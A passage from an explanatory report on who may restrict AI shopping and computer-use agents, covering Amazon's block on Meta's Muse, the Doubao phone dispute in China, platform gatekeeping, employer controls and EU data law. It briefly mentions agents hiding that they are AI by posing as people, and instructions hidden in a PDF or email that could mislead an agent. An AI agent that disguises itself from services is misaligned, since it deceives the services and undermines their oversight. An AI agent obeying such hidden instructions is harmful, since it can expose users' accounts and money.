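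Both rulings concerned only the temporary order, so no court had decided the main case at that point. Headlines about the appeal overstated what it had settled.

#### The block on Muse

Without waiting for a court ruling, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted.

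Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon claims that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage without reading them.

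Both statements may be true. Meta's software can store a password that the model never sees. That protects the password if an attacker misleads the model, but not if someone breaks into the storage, which Amazon has no way to inspect.

### Doubao on the Nubia M153

In China, app makers got a result within days without going to court. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was available only to developers and people in the industry. Users could speak a request, and the assistant would move between apps to place an order, track a parcel or reply to a message.

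Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that ZTE had given the assistant `INJECT_EVENTS`, the system-level permission that let it tap and swipe in other apps. Users can't grant this permission to an ordinary app, so the assistant needed ZTE's approval as well as the user's.

The makers of the other apps had no part in that decision. Users soon reported warnings and forced logouts from WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app. Some banking apps restricted the assistant. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also showed prompts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

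WeChat denied taking any specific action against Doubao and suggested that users might have triggered its existing security controls. That is plausible, because the assistant imitated a person's touches, as some malware does, and fraud controls look for this behavior. But WeChat's owner, Tencent, competes with ByteDance in AI, and an outsider can't tell from a forced logout whether the motive was security or competition.

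ByteDance gave way on 5 December and promised to adjust the assistant's abilities in certain situations, while calling for protection of users' lawful right to use AI (China Daily, 2025). It restricted the assistant in finance, rewards and games. The finance limits address the risk of theft, and the limits on rewards and games presumably protect schemes that depend on a real person's time, such as points for opening an app every day.

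Singapore Management University's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* quotes Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at the university. He was surprised that ZTE had granted system-level access without the app developers' consent, and that the matter became a full blockade so quickly. He expects coexistence to require trade-offs, such as paid app interfaces for agents or revenue sharing.

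The episode also added to a wider debate in China about data privacy and security. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, links it to the alarm that the open-source agent OpenClaw caused a few months later, and draws lessons from the debate for the United States.

### The case for a veto and the case against it

The best argument for letting a service refuse agents is that the service can see dangers the user can't. A bank can compare one payment with millions of others, and it often has to deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. If agents may pass as people, the bank loses one of its signals for detecting a thief's software. A user's consent also covers only that user. A WeChat account contains messages from other people, who haven't agreed to let ByteDance's assistant read them.

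In its October 2025 letter objecting to Comet, Amazon (2025) argued that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity replied that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). As with Muse, this answer covers only passwords, because screenshots of a signed-in account still go to the company's servers and can contain an address or past orders.

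Liability is a further reason for caution. Varakantham asks who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake without the user's explicit approval. A shop may have to refund an unwanted order even though its website worked properly and its staff did nothing wrong.

On the other side, people have always chosen the software they use to visit websites. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. If a shop could block any program it disliked, it could also keep out tools that compare prices or skip advertisements. Blocking agents would also take a useful aid away from people who can't easily use a mouse.

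The companies that refuse agents also have money at stake. Perplexity says Amazon would rather show customers ads and sponsored results than let an agent buy what they asked for. Amazon launched its own agentic products in 2025, so it isn't a neutral judge of which agents are safe. Varakantham expects agents to threaten apps' advertising income by reducing the time people spend in them.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which are expected to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly fair, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public and comes between the restaurant and its customers, while an agent in a signed-in account acts for one existing customer. Still, another technology company runs the agent and receives screenshots of Amazon's site.

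Concealment is the weakest part of the agent makers' position. An agent can identify itself and still have a right to use a service, and the service can then respond in ways short of a ban. The bank, for example, could let the agent fill in the payment form and then ask the owner for a fingerprint. Hossen's experiment, in which a service checked each approval against the user's original task, also depended on the service having information about what the user had authorised.

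Labeling an agent makes it easy to block. An agent that identifies itself may lose access to a store while one that poses as a person keeps it, so agent makers have little reason to be honest unless services accept some limit on their power to refuse agents. Neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Chinese app makers have established such a limit. A sensible rule would let services set strict conditions for payments and account changes, but require a better reason for keeping an agent from reading a product page or the user's own order history.

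European payment law already contains a condition of this sort. For most online payments, a bank must authenticate the customer using a method tied to the amount and the payee, and must show the customer both. The rule doesn't distinguish agents from people, so it does little if the agent can read the code on the owner's phone. If the bank requires a fingerprint instead, the owner is shown the amount and the payee, the two most important facts about the invoice, when approving the payment.

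### Platform owners compete with the agents they control

Apple, Google and Microsoft decide which permissions an agent can request on their systems, and all three offer agents themselves. Google has security reasons for keeping agents off Android's accessibility service, but it also decides which agents may use the safer alternative. A rival's agent may therefore lose access to the accessibility service without getting access to the alternative.

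Apple faces the same complaint about the Mac, because Siri skips the warnings that the macOS 27.3 beta shows for outside agents. Viticci replies that the warnings make most people safer.

That is a good defence of the warnings but a weaker one of Siri's exemption from them. Apple can argue that it already controls the operating system, so a prompt about Siri wouldn't protect users from Apple. In other companies' apps, Siri also depends on the functions that developers offer. However, a malicious email could mislead an agent made by any company, including Apple. If the purpose of a warning is to tell users that an agent could misuse their mail, the need for one depends on what the agent can read and do, and Siri is becoming able to read and do more.

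#### The European Commission and Android

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. Gatekeepers may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to spell out what this means for Android and AI. It wanted outside AI services to be able to use Android features as effectively as Google's own services, such as Gemini, can. The Commission had six months to finish. Such proceedings specify how a company must comply and don't themselves impose a fine.

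Google objected that Android was already open by design. It argued that further rules, often driven by competitors' grievances, would compromise users' privacy, security and innovation.

The security objection deserves weight, since malware could also exploit a function that operates other apps. But Google could grant another company's agent equal access while holding it to the same limits as Gemini's screen automation, and could check that company before approving it. The objection would be much stronger against a demand for more access than Gemini itself has.

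A rule of this kind covers only how the platform treats rival agents. Even if a phone gives ChatGPT the same access as Gemini, a bank can still refuse both.

### What employers can decide in advance

An employer has a simpler claim to set limits, because it usually owns the computer and controls the work accounts. It can set them before an employee sees a permission prompt, for example by listing the sites Claude in Chrome may use or by approving MCP connections centrally. On Windows, only an administrator can turn on the agent workspace.

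Some products also have managed settings that employees can't override. In Claude Code, an administrator can forbid particular tools and remove the mode that skips permission checks. The second control is probably more valuable, because many users switch those checks off. For an agent that works through the screen, the firmest control is to withhold the operating system permissions it needs, because a bug in the agent program can't restore them.

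Administrators can use the same power to widen access. A Mac administrator can install a configuration profile, a file of settings that the employee can't change. Before macOS 27, an employer could use such a profile to let an agent access files (Full Disk Access) and control the computer (Accessibility) without asking the user. Somebody at the computer still had to agree before the agent could view the screen (Screen Recording) or use the camera or microphone.

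macOS 27 disturbed this arrangement when it replaced the old Accessibility setting. Employers have a reasonable interest in silent grants, because a company with 5,000 Macs can't ask every employee to find the right switch. But Apple's careful warnings protect nobody if a profile has answered them beforehand. The employee may not know that an agent can read the disk, and the disk may hold private messages as well as work.

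An employer's approval also does not bind anyone outside the company. If the bakery's accountant adds the bank to the agent's list of permitted sites, the agent program will open the bank's site, but the bank can still block the agent.

### What data protection and AI law require

Clicking "Allow" doesn't always count legally as consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. An employee who fears annoying the boss may not be free to refuse, so employers can rarely rely on their staff's consent.

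Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. The bakery owner doesn't need the supplier's consent to read an invoice and pay it, because a contract or a legitimate business interest can be enough. But the owner's permission doesn't override the rights of the staff whose payroll records are on the same laptop. The law exempts purely personal or household activities, but a business can't use that exemption, and neither can a company that processes data to provide the agent.

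Several duties apply whichever ground the owner relies on. For the invoice, they come close to least privilege:

| Duty under the GDPR | What it would mean for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The agent's maker can't reuse the email for an incompatible purpose |
| Data minimisation | The agent reads the data needed for the payment, not the whole mailbox |
| Data protection by default | Narrow access is the starting point, without a setting that the owner has to find |
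| Security | Safeguards match the risk, including the risk of instructions hidden in the PDF |

The duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. The bakery would normally be the controller for its payroll and its suppliers' details. A company that runs the model on the bakery's behalf would be a "processor", which must have a contract with the bakery and follow its instructions. If that company also uses the screenshots for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. This division is harder to apply when an agent decides during a task which files to open, but the agent doesn't become legally responsible.

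The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. It warned against setting an agent's purposes too broadly and giving it more personal data than the task needs. The report was an early survey of the issues rather than detailed guidance, so it doesn't address whether a single permission covering a whole mailbox is acceptable. The principle of data minimisation suggests that it often isn't, at least where the service offers a narrower permission.

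A separate EU rule generally requires consent to read information stored on a user's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Opening the supplier's PDF should qualify for this exception, but searching every folder in case something proves useful is harder to defend.

The EU's AI Act has no special category for computer use agents. Its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while one that pays invoices normally would not. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee and stop them, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties.

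The Act also requires AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. That could apply when an agent sends a message to the flour supplier. It doesn't clearly apply when an agent clicks through a shop's website, because the agent is interacting with a server, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over the user-agent string.
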